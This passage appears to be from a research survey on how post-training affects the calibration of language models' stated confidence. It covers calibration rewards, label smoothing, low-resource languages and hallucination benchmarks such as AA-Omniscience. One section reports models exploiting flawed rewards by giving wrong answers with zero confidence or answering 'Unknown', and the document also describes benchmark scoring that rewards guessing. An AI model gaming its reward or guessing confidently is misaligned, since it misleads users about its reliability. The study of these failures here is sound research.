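When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the known questions, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on another. Keeping the known questions and applying label smoothing, or a similar penalty on high confidence, to those questions alone worked better. This cut the ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.112 to 0.025 without reducing accuracy. Applying the penalty to every question reduced accuracy, because the model also needs to gain confidence in what it is learning for the first time.

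### A reward for truthful confidence

If correctness rewards lead to overconfidence because they ignore what confidence the model states, then a reward that takes it into account should help. The researchers behind *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. With z equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

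z − (c − z)²

The first part rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = p² − (c − p)²

This is highest when c equals p. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Average reward from correctness alone | Average reward from RLCR |
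|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, its average reward is p². That is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0.04 for one with a 20% chance, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The best policy under this reward is therefore both calibrated and as accurate as possible.

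In the HotpotQA experiment, RLCR performed much better than the correctness reward on stated confidence and about as well on accuracy:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR also improved discrimination. Its AUROC on the six other tests was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for the correctness reward, so it did more than lower every confidence by a similar amount. On mathematics problems, *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports a smaller fall in ECE, from 0.26 to 0.10.

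The researchers also tried an alternative that needs more compute. They left the overconfident model unchanged and trained a second large model as a classifier to predict whether the first model's answers were right. This came close on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07. On the other tests, the best classifier had an ECE of 0.24, but its AUROC was only 0.58.

### Rewards that make wrong answers pay

The balance between the two parts of the reward affects accuracy. In July 2026, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* compared a range of rewards, mainly on Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. When the reward is the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Accuracy fell almost to zero under this reward and under log loss alone.

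Doubling the weight of the Brier score in RLCR's reward creates a subtler version of the same problem. If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model reports that confidence truthfully, it earns p × (2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. On those questions, the model does better to give a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. In the experiment with altered HotpotQA questions, accuracy with the doubled weight was 9.6% instead of 20.3% on hard questions, and 53.0% instead of 63.2% on easy ones. Some models trained on rewards with this flaw ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Weighting calibration too heavily can therefore reduce accuracy, especially on difficult questions.

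Among the rewards without this flaw, the correctness reward produced the most overconfident models, while the RLCR reward produced well-calibrated ones. Rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily generally lowered confidence further. The correctness reward doesn't itself favor high confidence, so the overconfidence must come from the starting model or from side effects of training, and the reward does nothing to correct it.

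Ma and colleagues found that RLCR reduced accuracy even with the normal weight. On a 2024 mathematics competition, RLCR scored 32.8%, while GRPO with a correctness reward scored 42.5%. Their alternative, DCPO, trains the reasoning and answer tokens only on the correctness reward, and the tokens that state confidence only on a separate reward. The target for the stated confidence combines whether that answer was correct with the share of correct answers among all those sampled for the question. Over the five mathematics tests, DCPO had 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When Ma and colleagues instead trained all the tokens on a combined reward, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE doubled to 0.258.

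Other experiments found little or no loss of accuracy with RLCR, and the competition has only 30 questions, so the loss probably depends on the training set-up. DCPO's results still show that a model's stated confidence can become better calibrated without changing how the model learns to solve problems.

### Confidence levels that training never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples, including the confidence it states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) measured the confidence that three open models stated before any training with calibration rewards. The models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence was high even when their answers were wrong.

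They prove that the pressure to make a particular confidence level more or less likely is proportional to how often the model already outputs it. If a model outputs 40% in one response out of a thousand, a group of eight samples will include that level less than 1% of the time. Training may then rarely reinforce 40%, even when it would have received a higher reward. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with correct answers that the starting model almost never produces.

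After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still relied on a few high confidence levels. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. According to the paper, AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, but its main results table lists an AUROC on mathematics of 0.72 for the starting model and 0.82 after RLCR, so the narrow range of confidence limited the improvement but did not prevent it.

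A short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and replaced the confidence stated in each response with the average of two numbers, the share of the 50 that were right and a score of 1 if that response was right or 0 if it was wrong. If 60% of the responses were right, a right one would get 80% confidence and a wrong one 30%. They included equal numbers of responses at each confidence level and trained the model on the reasoning only when the answer was right.

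When RLCR started from this model, its ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general reasoning and factual questions, and its accuracy rose slightly on both. Four other methods that reward calibration also improved. SFT alone reduced calibration error, but its AUROC on the general questions was 0.61, lower than the starting model's 0.66.

### Reinforcement learning or the reward

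Overconfidence in a model's stated confidence comes mainly from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. Training with the correctness reward and with RLCR used the same base model, algorithm and questions, but ECE was 0.37 with the correctness reward and 0.03 with RLCR. Leng and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion for RLHF, since retraining the reward model reduced calibration error while the prompts and algorithm stayed the same. SFT on familiar questions can also produce overconfidence, without any reinforcement learning.

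The evidence is less favorable to reinforcement learning when confidence means the probability of an answer that follows written reasoning. If nearly all responses end in a decision with a probability above 99%, a better reward for whole responses has few less confident ones to reinforce. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* therefore trained the decision token directly, pushing its probability toward an even split across the options when the answer was wrong and toward certainty when it was right. For Qwen3-1.7B on CommonsenseQA, this cut the ECE from 0.244 to 0.160 at the same accuracy, but SFT without reasoning achieved a much lower ECE of 0.074.

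RLCR and similar rewards also need a way to check answers against the correct ones. Ordinary preference training has only labelers' judgments, and PPO-M and PPO-C treat a high rating as a sign that an answer deserves confidence. Where labelers can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, PPO-M and PPO-C can at best match the model's confidence to how much labelers like its answers.

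## Calibration where training data is scarce

A single expected calibration error (ECE) for a whole test can hide confidence smoothing. Suppose nine in ten questions are about a field that the model's training data covers well, and the model gets 90% of those right. The rest are about a thinly coveredField, where it gets 40% right. Its overall accuracy is 85%, so if it gives every answer 85% confidence, its ECE is zero. But it is 5 points underconfident in the well-covered field and 45 points overconfident in the thinly covered one, where a user who relied on its stated confidence would expect 15 wrong answers per 100 questions and get 60.

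AUROC would partly reveal the problem here. This model scores 0.50, and it would score 0.68 if it stated 90% confidence in one field and 40% in the other. But a good AUROC doesn't rule out smoothing, because a model could rank its answers well within each field and still be much too confident throughout the field with little training data.

### Calibration within groups

Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, propose a stricter standard that the model in the example would fail. It requires calibration within each group of questions and answers:

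P(answer is right | confidence = p, group = g) = p

This must hold for every confidence level p and every group g. Ordinary calibration is the special case where all questions form one group. To meet the stricter standard, the model in the example would have to average 90% confidence in the first field and 40% in the second. The choice of groups matters because a group that mixed the two fields would hide the errors again.

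Manggala and colleagues form groups automatically by using a small language model to turn each question and answer into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. They divide the space of these lists into regions and, within each region, replace each confidence score with the share of labeled answers with similar scores that were right. Across five question sets, their methods improved calibration within groups by around 10% to 40%.

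Domains with little training data usually have few labeled answers too, so accuracy there is hard to measure. With 50 labeled answers and a true accuracy of 40%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, and splitting the answers by confidence level makes the error larger within each group. One version of the method shares information between regions to reduce this error.

### Supervised fine-tuning tested in 42 languages

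Languages are useful for studying calibration where training data is scarce, because researchers can ask a model the same questions in each one. In January 2026, Huang and colleagues published the most direct test so far of how post-training affects confidence in such domains. They applied SFT to three base models using instructions in high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text). They then gave the models multiple-choice exam questions in 29 languages (MMLU-ProX, with up to ten options) and 42 languages (GlobalMMLU, with four). They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to an answer, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%.

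These are the averages over all the languages in GlobalMMLU. "Smoothed" means SFT with label smoothing at a rate of 0.1.

| Model and SFT data | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, base | ECE, SFT | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 32.6% | 37.2% | 37.0% | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu3Mixture | 32.6% | 35.9% | 36.0% | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
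| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 35.4% | 37.2% | 37.4% | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu3Mixture | 35.4% | 39.1% | 39.4% | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.8% | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu3Mixture | 43.1% | 44.0% | 44.1% | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Gemma2-2B changed the most. After training on OpenHermes, its accuracy rose by less than 5 points, while its average confidence rose from at most 38% to about 69%, assuming nearly all of its calibration error after training was overconfidence.

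The clearest result for a domain with little training data comes from Yoruba, a West African language that did not appear in the SFT data. SFT in other languages raised confidence in Yoruba answers but did not change their accuracy.

Mistral-7B's average ECE on MMLU-ProX fell after SFT, from 0.150 to 0.132 with one dataset and 0.129 with the other, although Huang and colleagues report worse calibration in every language. They also summarize the accuracy gains as marginal or absent, but Gemma2-2B's accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 13.7% to 25.3%. Confidence smoothing would require overconfidence to grow more in Yoruba than in English, and an average over 42 languages can't show whether it did.

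The experiment also covers only SFT, on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It shows that post-training can raise confidence without raising accuracy in a domain with little training data, but it doesn't show that training on human preferences does so.

### Preference training in thin domains

No published experiment seems to have repeated this test with RLHF or DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* comes closest. It compares SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same model, but it uses seven general benchmarks, such as TriviaQA and GSM8K.

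Preference training could plausibly shift a model's confidence in either direction where training data is scarce. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out that reward models learn from small datasets that mostly cover common subjects. They argue that RLHF may therefore teach a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, or to settle into a generic style that leaves out rare details. Hedging would lower the model's stated confidence on obscure subjects, while a generic style could make it sound equally sure of everything. The survey doesn't test which effect is larger.

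Released models provide some indirect evidence. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration in more than 100 languages across eight model families. In one experiment, LLaMA3 wrote out solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and its confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens it generated. The last column below adds ECE to accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

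| Language | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64% | 0.154 | 79% |
| German | 55% | 0.291 | 84% |
| Japanese | 45% | 0.394 | 84% |
| Thai | 41% | 0.429 | 84% |
| Bengali | 18% | 0.691 | 87% |

This looks a lot like the two-field example. Accuracy fell by 46 points between English and Bengali, while confidence rose slightly. But confidence averaged over every token partly reflects how predictable the wording is, so a fluent wrong solution can score highly. When the researchers instead asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability of "True", the ECE barely differed between English (0.110) and the other languages (0.126 on average).

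On multiple-choice questions, Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Its accuracy fell by 31 points between English and Yoruba, while its implied average confidence fell by only about 22, so it was more overconfident in Yoruba. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English and tended to be underconfident elsewhere. In Yoruba, both models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, with 27.4% for LLaMA3 and 26.4% for Aya, but LLaMA3's ECE was 0.082 and Aya's was 0.301. Scarce training data evidently doesn't make every model equally overconfident.

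(Some of LLaMA3's figures for other languages are hard to reconcile. In Chinese, it has an ECE of 0.42 and a Brier score of 0.196. With an accuracy of 23%, that combination would normally require confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but its AUROC is 0.51.)

Zhou and colleagues link these patterns to post-training, which for LLaMA3 was mainly in English. But they compared models from different developers rather than base models with their post-trained versions, so pretraining could explain much of the difference. Qwen2.5, whose pretraining text covered 29 languages, had an ECE 5.5 points higher outside English than in English. The gap was 1.6 points for Qwen3, which was pretrained on twice as much text covering 119 languages.

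### Why a uniform correction is not enough

Label smoothing worked well in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which raises the question of whether it could solve the problem of thin domains in general. With a smoothing rate β, the training loss becomes, apart from a constant,

(1 − β) × log loss + β × KL(uniform ‖ model)

The second term penalizes uneven probabilities. In SFT, the options are all the tokens in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and a β of 0.1, the target probability is just over 90% for the correct token and one in a million for each of the others.

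Suppose an answer deserves confidence c. A model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly gives it

(1 − β) × c + β / K

where K is the number of options. With four options and a β of 0.1, 90% becomes 83.5% and 40% becomes 38.5%. The formula contains nothing about the subject of the question, so two answers with the same confidence get the same correction. Applying it to the model that always states 85% gives:

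| β | Confidence in both fields | Error in the well-covered field | Error in the thin field | Pooled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 5 points too low | 45 points too high | 0 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 11 points too low | 39 points too high | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 50 points too low | None | 0.45 |

Correcting calibration this way in the field with little training data damages it in the field with plenty. A developer who checked only the expected calibration error (ECE) pooled across both fields would see no reason to change the model, because the pooled error is zero before the correction.

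Label smoothing acts during training, so its effect needn't match the formula exactly. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, it seems to have worked mostly by stopping SFT from inflating confidence. With it, Gemma2-2B ended with an ECE of 0.044, close to the base model's 0.051. Label smoothing gives the model no information about which domains have little training data, so its usefulness there depends on whether the base model's confidence already differs as it should between those domains and well-covered ones.

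The benefits of label smoothing also vary between models. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that it improved calibration for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but much less for the 3-billion and 1-billion versions. They attribute this to the combination of a large vocabulary and a small hidden size (the number of values the network uses to represent the text at each position). They argue that models with this combination have trouble concentrating probability on one token, so they don't become overconfident enough for smoothing to help. They say that capping the scores a model gives to tokens can restore the benefit. Gemma 2 models have such a cap, which may be why Gemma2-2B gained so much despite its size.

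The same paper suggests why SFT harms calibration on unfamiliar material. Fine-tuning tends to make a network's internal features more alike, which loosens the upper limit that a theorem by Oh and colleagues sets on calibration error outside the training data. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since a looser limit allows larger errors without showing that they occur.

Temperature scaling has the same weakness as label smoothing, even though a single temperature largely fixed the calibration of early RLHF models. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, fitting one temperature to all languages slightly worsened LLaMA3's ECE, from 0.224 to 0.234. Reading confidence from layers chosen separately for each language cut the ECE to 0.060. That method needs labeled answers in every language, and corrections fitted separately to each group generally need labels for every group.

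### Facts that appear once

Training data can also be scarce for some topics within a single language. Badhe and colleagues list rare diseases, local laws, less documented cultures and neglected periods of history. Researchers can estimate coverage of individual facts directly by counting relevant documents.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched several pretraining datasets for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

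Two checks suggest that models do worse on rare questions because they saw few relevant documents in training, not because the questions are harder. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had previously had many documents. Models have improved since, but even the strongest ones that Calderon and colleagues tested recalled obscure facts much less reliably than popular ones.

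*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a lower limit on errors from how many facts appear only once. It considers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. The singleton rate s is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

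E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures miscalibration at one probability threshold. If δ is zero and 20% of 100 million training examples contain a birthday that appears only once in the data, the model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time.

The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20% of the examples so far have appeared only once, then about 20% of future questions will concern facts that haven't appeared at all. The model has to guess at those or answer that it doesn't know, and a calibrated base model gives that answer only about as often as it appears in the training text.

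The limit applies to a model's error rate and doesn't imply that the model is overconfident. A base model that spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates will nearly always be wrong, but its confidence in any one date is only 0.3%, so it is calibrated. Post-training can teach the model to say "I don't know", which reduces errors, or it can concentrate the guesses on a single date, which leaves the error rate unchanged and raises agreement between samples to 100%.

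Rewards for correctness alone favor guessing over saying "I don't know", because only a guess has a chance of earning the reward. They are also poor at teaching the missing facts, as the nearly unchanged SimpleQA scores showed. Human labelers might reward an honest "I don't know", but only if they prefer it to a confidently stated date that they can't check.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship on small models. The first were bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, trained on facts about movies. As the share of facts seen once in training went from zero to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about zero to 50%.

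They then fine-tuned small transformer models on invented biographies and deliberately made some of the models overconfident by repeating a few of the examples. For T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. Miscalibration rose, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, the reduction was only 8% to 10%, and the examples had to be repeated at the start of training.

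So worse calibration can go along with fewer false statements, probably because an overconfident model more often generates the facts it has learned well. Miao and Kearns warn that it may favor repeated facts too much. Favoring well-learned facts helps when the model chooses what to write about, but not when a user asks about a particular obscure person.

### Whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy

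Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested six post-trained models on factual questions about movie directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in each answer. Confidence in wrong answers averaged 76.5%.

Between 40% and 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers named someone or something better known than the right answer, measured by how many Wikipedia language editions have a page on it. This tendency was strongest for basketball players, where accuracy was lowest. When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, it kept naming the same well-known cities. Only 13% of its wrong birthplaces were distinct, compared with about 80% of its wrong answers about movies and songs.

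Confidence fell on less familiar material, but more clearly for some topics than others. For movies and songs, all six models were more confident when more Wikipedia articles mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer they gave. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.61 after controlling for how well known the subject and the answer were separately. For basketball players, they ranged from −0.04 to 0.19 in the three models tested. The correlation was weakest where the models knew least, but the article counts for most players were also so low that they varied little, which made a correlation harder to detect.

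When Ni and colleagues added the popularity measures to the models' own confidence and recalibrated it, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 76.5% to 25.4%, and ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050. This effectively corrects confidence within groups, because it uses information about the question that the original confidence largely did not reflect.

Stated confidence can be even less responsive. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) asked models to recommend products and checked whether the products were in the catalog. On Amazon data, when users' target items were among the least popular, the share of recommended products in the catalog fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for a Mistral model and from 50.0% to 40.0% for Claude. Average stated confidence hardly changed for either model. In these cases, the Mistral model had an ECE of 0.588, which implies an average confidence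 of about 87%.

This also made the confidence useless for filtering out nonexistent products. The researchers tried discarding low-confidence recommendations in 48 combinations of model, data and threshold. The share of nonexistent products fell by a median of 0.02 percentage points, and it rose in 18 of the combinations.

Recommending products is an unusual test of knowledge, since a model may never have seen the catalog. Both studies show that confidence can stay high as training data gets scarcer, but they tested only post-trained models, not the base versions, so it remains unclear how much of this was already present after pretraining.

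### What models learn from training on their own accuracy

If a model's confidence doesn't fall enough by itself, a developer can train the model to predict when it will be right. Most of the training questions will come from subjects with plenty of labeled answers, so this ability has to carry over to subjects with few. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) examined what carries over.

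They used ten open models, eight of them post-trained, and factual multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, they recorded two numbers. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were, whichever option they favored:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / ln(number of options)

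Entropy here measures how spread out the model's probabilities are across the options. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all the probability on one option. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer therefore has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

The researchers then trained a LoRA add-on and a simple readout of the network's activations to predict accuracy from the question, before the model answered. The test questions came from different topics than the training questions. Before this training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. Afterward, the trained prediction had a correlation of 0.73. (Some of the improvement may come from reading the confidence from activations instead of asking for it in words.)

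What the prediction followed depended on how close the test questions were to the training questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the results were:

| Questions used for training and testing | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, where test and training topics were similar | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, where they were quite different | 0.81 | 0.94 |

In medicine, the prediction was close to the model's actual accuracy when the model was reliably right, but much too high when the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. The prediction never fell below 25%, the level expected from guessing, although accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

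Models trained on arithmetic also switched from predicting accuracy to predicting consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the models' predictions matched consistency instead of accuracy. During training, the models learned to predict consistency first and accuracy later, and they could predict accuracy only on questions similar to the training data.

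Their explanation is that on any subject, a model can detect how concentrated its answers are, but it can learn how often it is right only from subjects where someone has graded its answers.

Post-training on rewards can make answers more consistent without making them more accurate, as in the district capitals example. A prediction that follows consistency would then rise even though the model had learned nothing. Yax and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they kept each model's answers fixed while training the prediction. Their models were also small and answered without reasoning.

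Consistency is a useful signal in an unfamiliar domain, because a model that gives varying answers to the same question usually doesn't know the answer. But it doesn't reveal errors that a model makes every time, such as those Ni and colleagues found when models fell back on a few famous cities. Detecting these errors requires graded answers from the same domain, and Yax and colleagues' evidence suggests that grading answers in one domain with scarce data would help little in another.

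## Tests of public systems and how people read their confidence

The companies behind the leading commercial models don't release base versions, and they seldom describe their post-training in enough detail to connect a result to a training stage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration. OpenAI had earlier published plots of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Outsiders can still test how a finished model behaves when it lacks the relevant knowledge, and how much people trust its answers.

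### How AA-Omniscience scores wrong answers

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests most leading models for this behavior. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the test, which had 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tested them on models from many labs to keep the set hard. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

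Models answer from memory, without tools. The prompt asks for just the answer and adds that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs one, and an abstention earns nothing. The firm also reports

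hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

A hallucination rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. The formula leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate isn't the share of the model's answers that are false, although the name is easy to read that way.

### The rates in autumn 2026

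In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and replaced the test with a 3,000-question version. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. The firm measured rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November, both at maximum reasoning effort.

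For some models, the published figures are enough to work out how many questions they got right and wrong. These are approximate numbers per 100 questions:

| Model | Net score | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 11% | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 69% | 68 | 22 | 10 |

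(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to 100. The rate for Fable 5.1 follows from its accuracy and net score.)

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of the three but had the lowest net score, because it also gave about four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. A user who believed every answer would be wrong about 7% of the time with Carbon and about 24% with Fable 5.1.

These rates can change a lot from one release to the next. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on the original test in November 2025 but had a hallucination rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have abstained far more often on questions it couldn't answer. (The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the newer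 question set, so it doesn't show that the later model guesses more.)

The large change in abstention and small change in accuracy fit the view that post-training can change how a model presents its knowledge while adding little to it. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol may also differ in pretraining, so comparing them can't show that post-training caused the change in abstention.

### A rate of guessing

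AA-Omniscience records only whether a model answered and does not collect confidence ratings from it. Whether a model answers depends on both its confidence and the minimum confidence at which it will answer.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has 90% confidence in its answers to 50 questions and 30% confidence in its answers to another 50. If it answers only when its confidence is above 50%, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong and abstains on the other 50. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, is 5/55, or 9%. If it answers everything, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and the rate is 100%. The model's knowledge and calibration are the same in both cases, so the rate rises only because the model guesses more often.

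A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are reliable. In Jackson and colleagues' original results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort had 39% and 81%. Those figures imply that Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 49. Leaving out partly right answers, about 42% of Haiku's answers and 44% of GPT-5's were right, although GPT-5's hallucination rate was about three times as high.

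A calibration curve requires a confidence figure for every answer. Abstentions give only a single cutoff, and its value is unknown. The prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, so two models could reasonably have different cutoffs.

Results by subject could help show whether models guess more where they know less, which would be a behavioral counterpart of confidence smoothing. Jackson and colleagues found that the best model depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. But the firm's subject chart shows net scores, which can be low because of either ignorance or guessing. The chart also scales scores separately within each subject, from the worst model to the best, so one model's results can't be compared across subjects. Outsiders can't easily make these comparisons themselves,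 because Jackson and colleagues released only a tenth of the original questions and warn that this is too few for reliable results by subject.

All the questions are also in English, and many come from American and British sources. They are obscure enough to test the limits of a model's knowledge, but they don't cover the languages and places with the least training text.

### When guessing pays

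*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, derives a lower limit on errors from facts that appear only once in the training data. It also argues that ordinary tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Developers who select models by their benchmark scores will then tend to select models that guess.

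A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average score for answering is

p − k × (1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With AA-Omniscience's penalty of one point, a model should answer when its answer has more than a 50% chance of being correct. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to answer. A well-calibrated model could then do well at any threshold by changing only which questions it declines to answer.

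OpenAI's article introducing the paper in September 2025 compares two of its own models on SimpleQA. The last two columns apply AA-Omniscience's formulas to the published percentages:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | 99% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | 33% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first. It answered about twice as many questions as the newer model but got only two more right per hundred asked. Accuracy alone can therefore hide a large difference in how often models give wrong answers. The comparison doesn't show that benchmark scoring caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in other ways too.

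The argument also explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model that answered every question and added "I'm about 20% sure" where appropriate would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark as one that always sounded certain. This scoring rewards answering regardless of how confident the wording is, so other training rewards can shape the wording, including reward models that tend to give confident answers higher scores.

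Penalizing errors also has drawbacks. A model that refused every question would get a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Even the most cautious of those models, however, attempted 42% of the questions. The researchers suggest that a later version of the test could halve the penalty, which would lower the confidence needed to justify an answer to one in three.

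Some influential rankings have started to penalize wrong guesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the firm's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. With these weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would raise its expected score by guessing once more only if its chance of being right were above about 58%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the threshold would be about 84%. A developer trying to raise its model's score on this index would therefore want the model to abstain when unsure.

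### Stated confidence in six models

Tests that ask public models for a confidence figure come closer to measuring calibration. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) reports such a test of six models on a very narrow task. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Each model matched the answers to the writers' ages and genders and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match.

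Lee used these texts because they run against stereotype. The 17-year-old wrote formally and abstractly, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Over 1,081 sessions, Lee varied the instructions and the order of the ages and answers. The table shows accuracy and average confidence when the model had no information about where the texts came from. The last column shows the correlation between confidence and correctness across four versions of the matching task.

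| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
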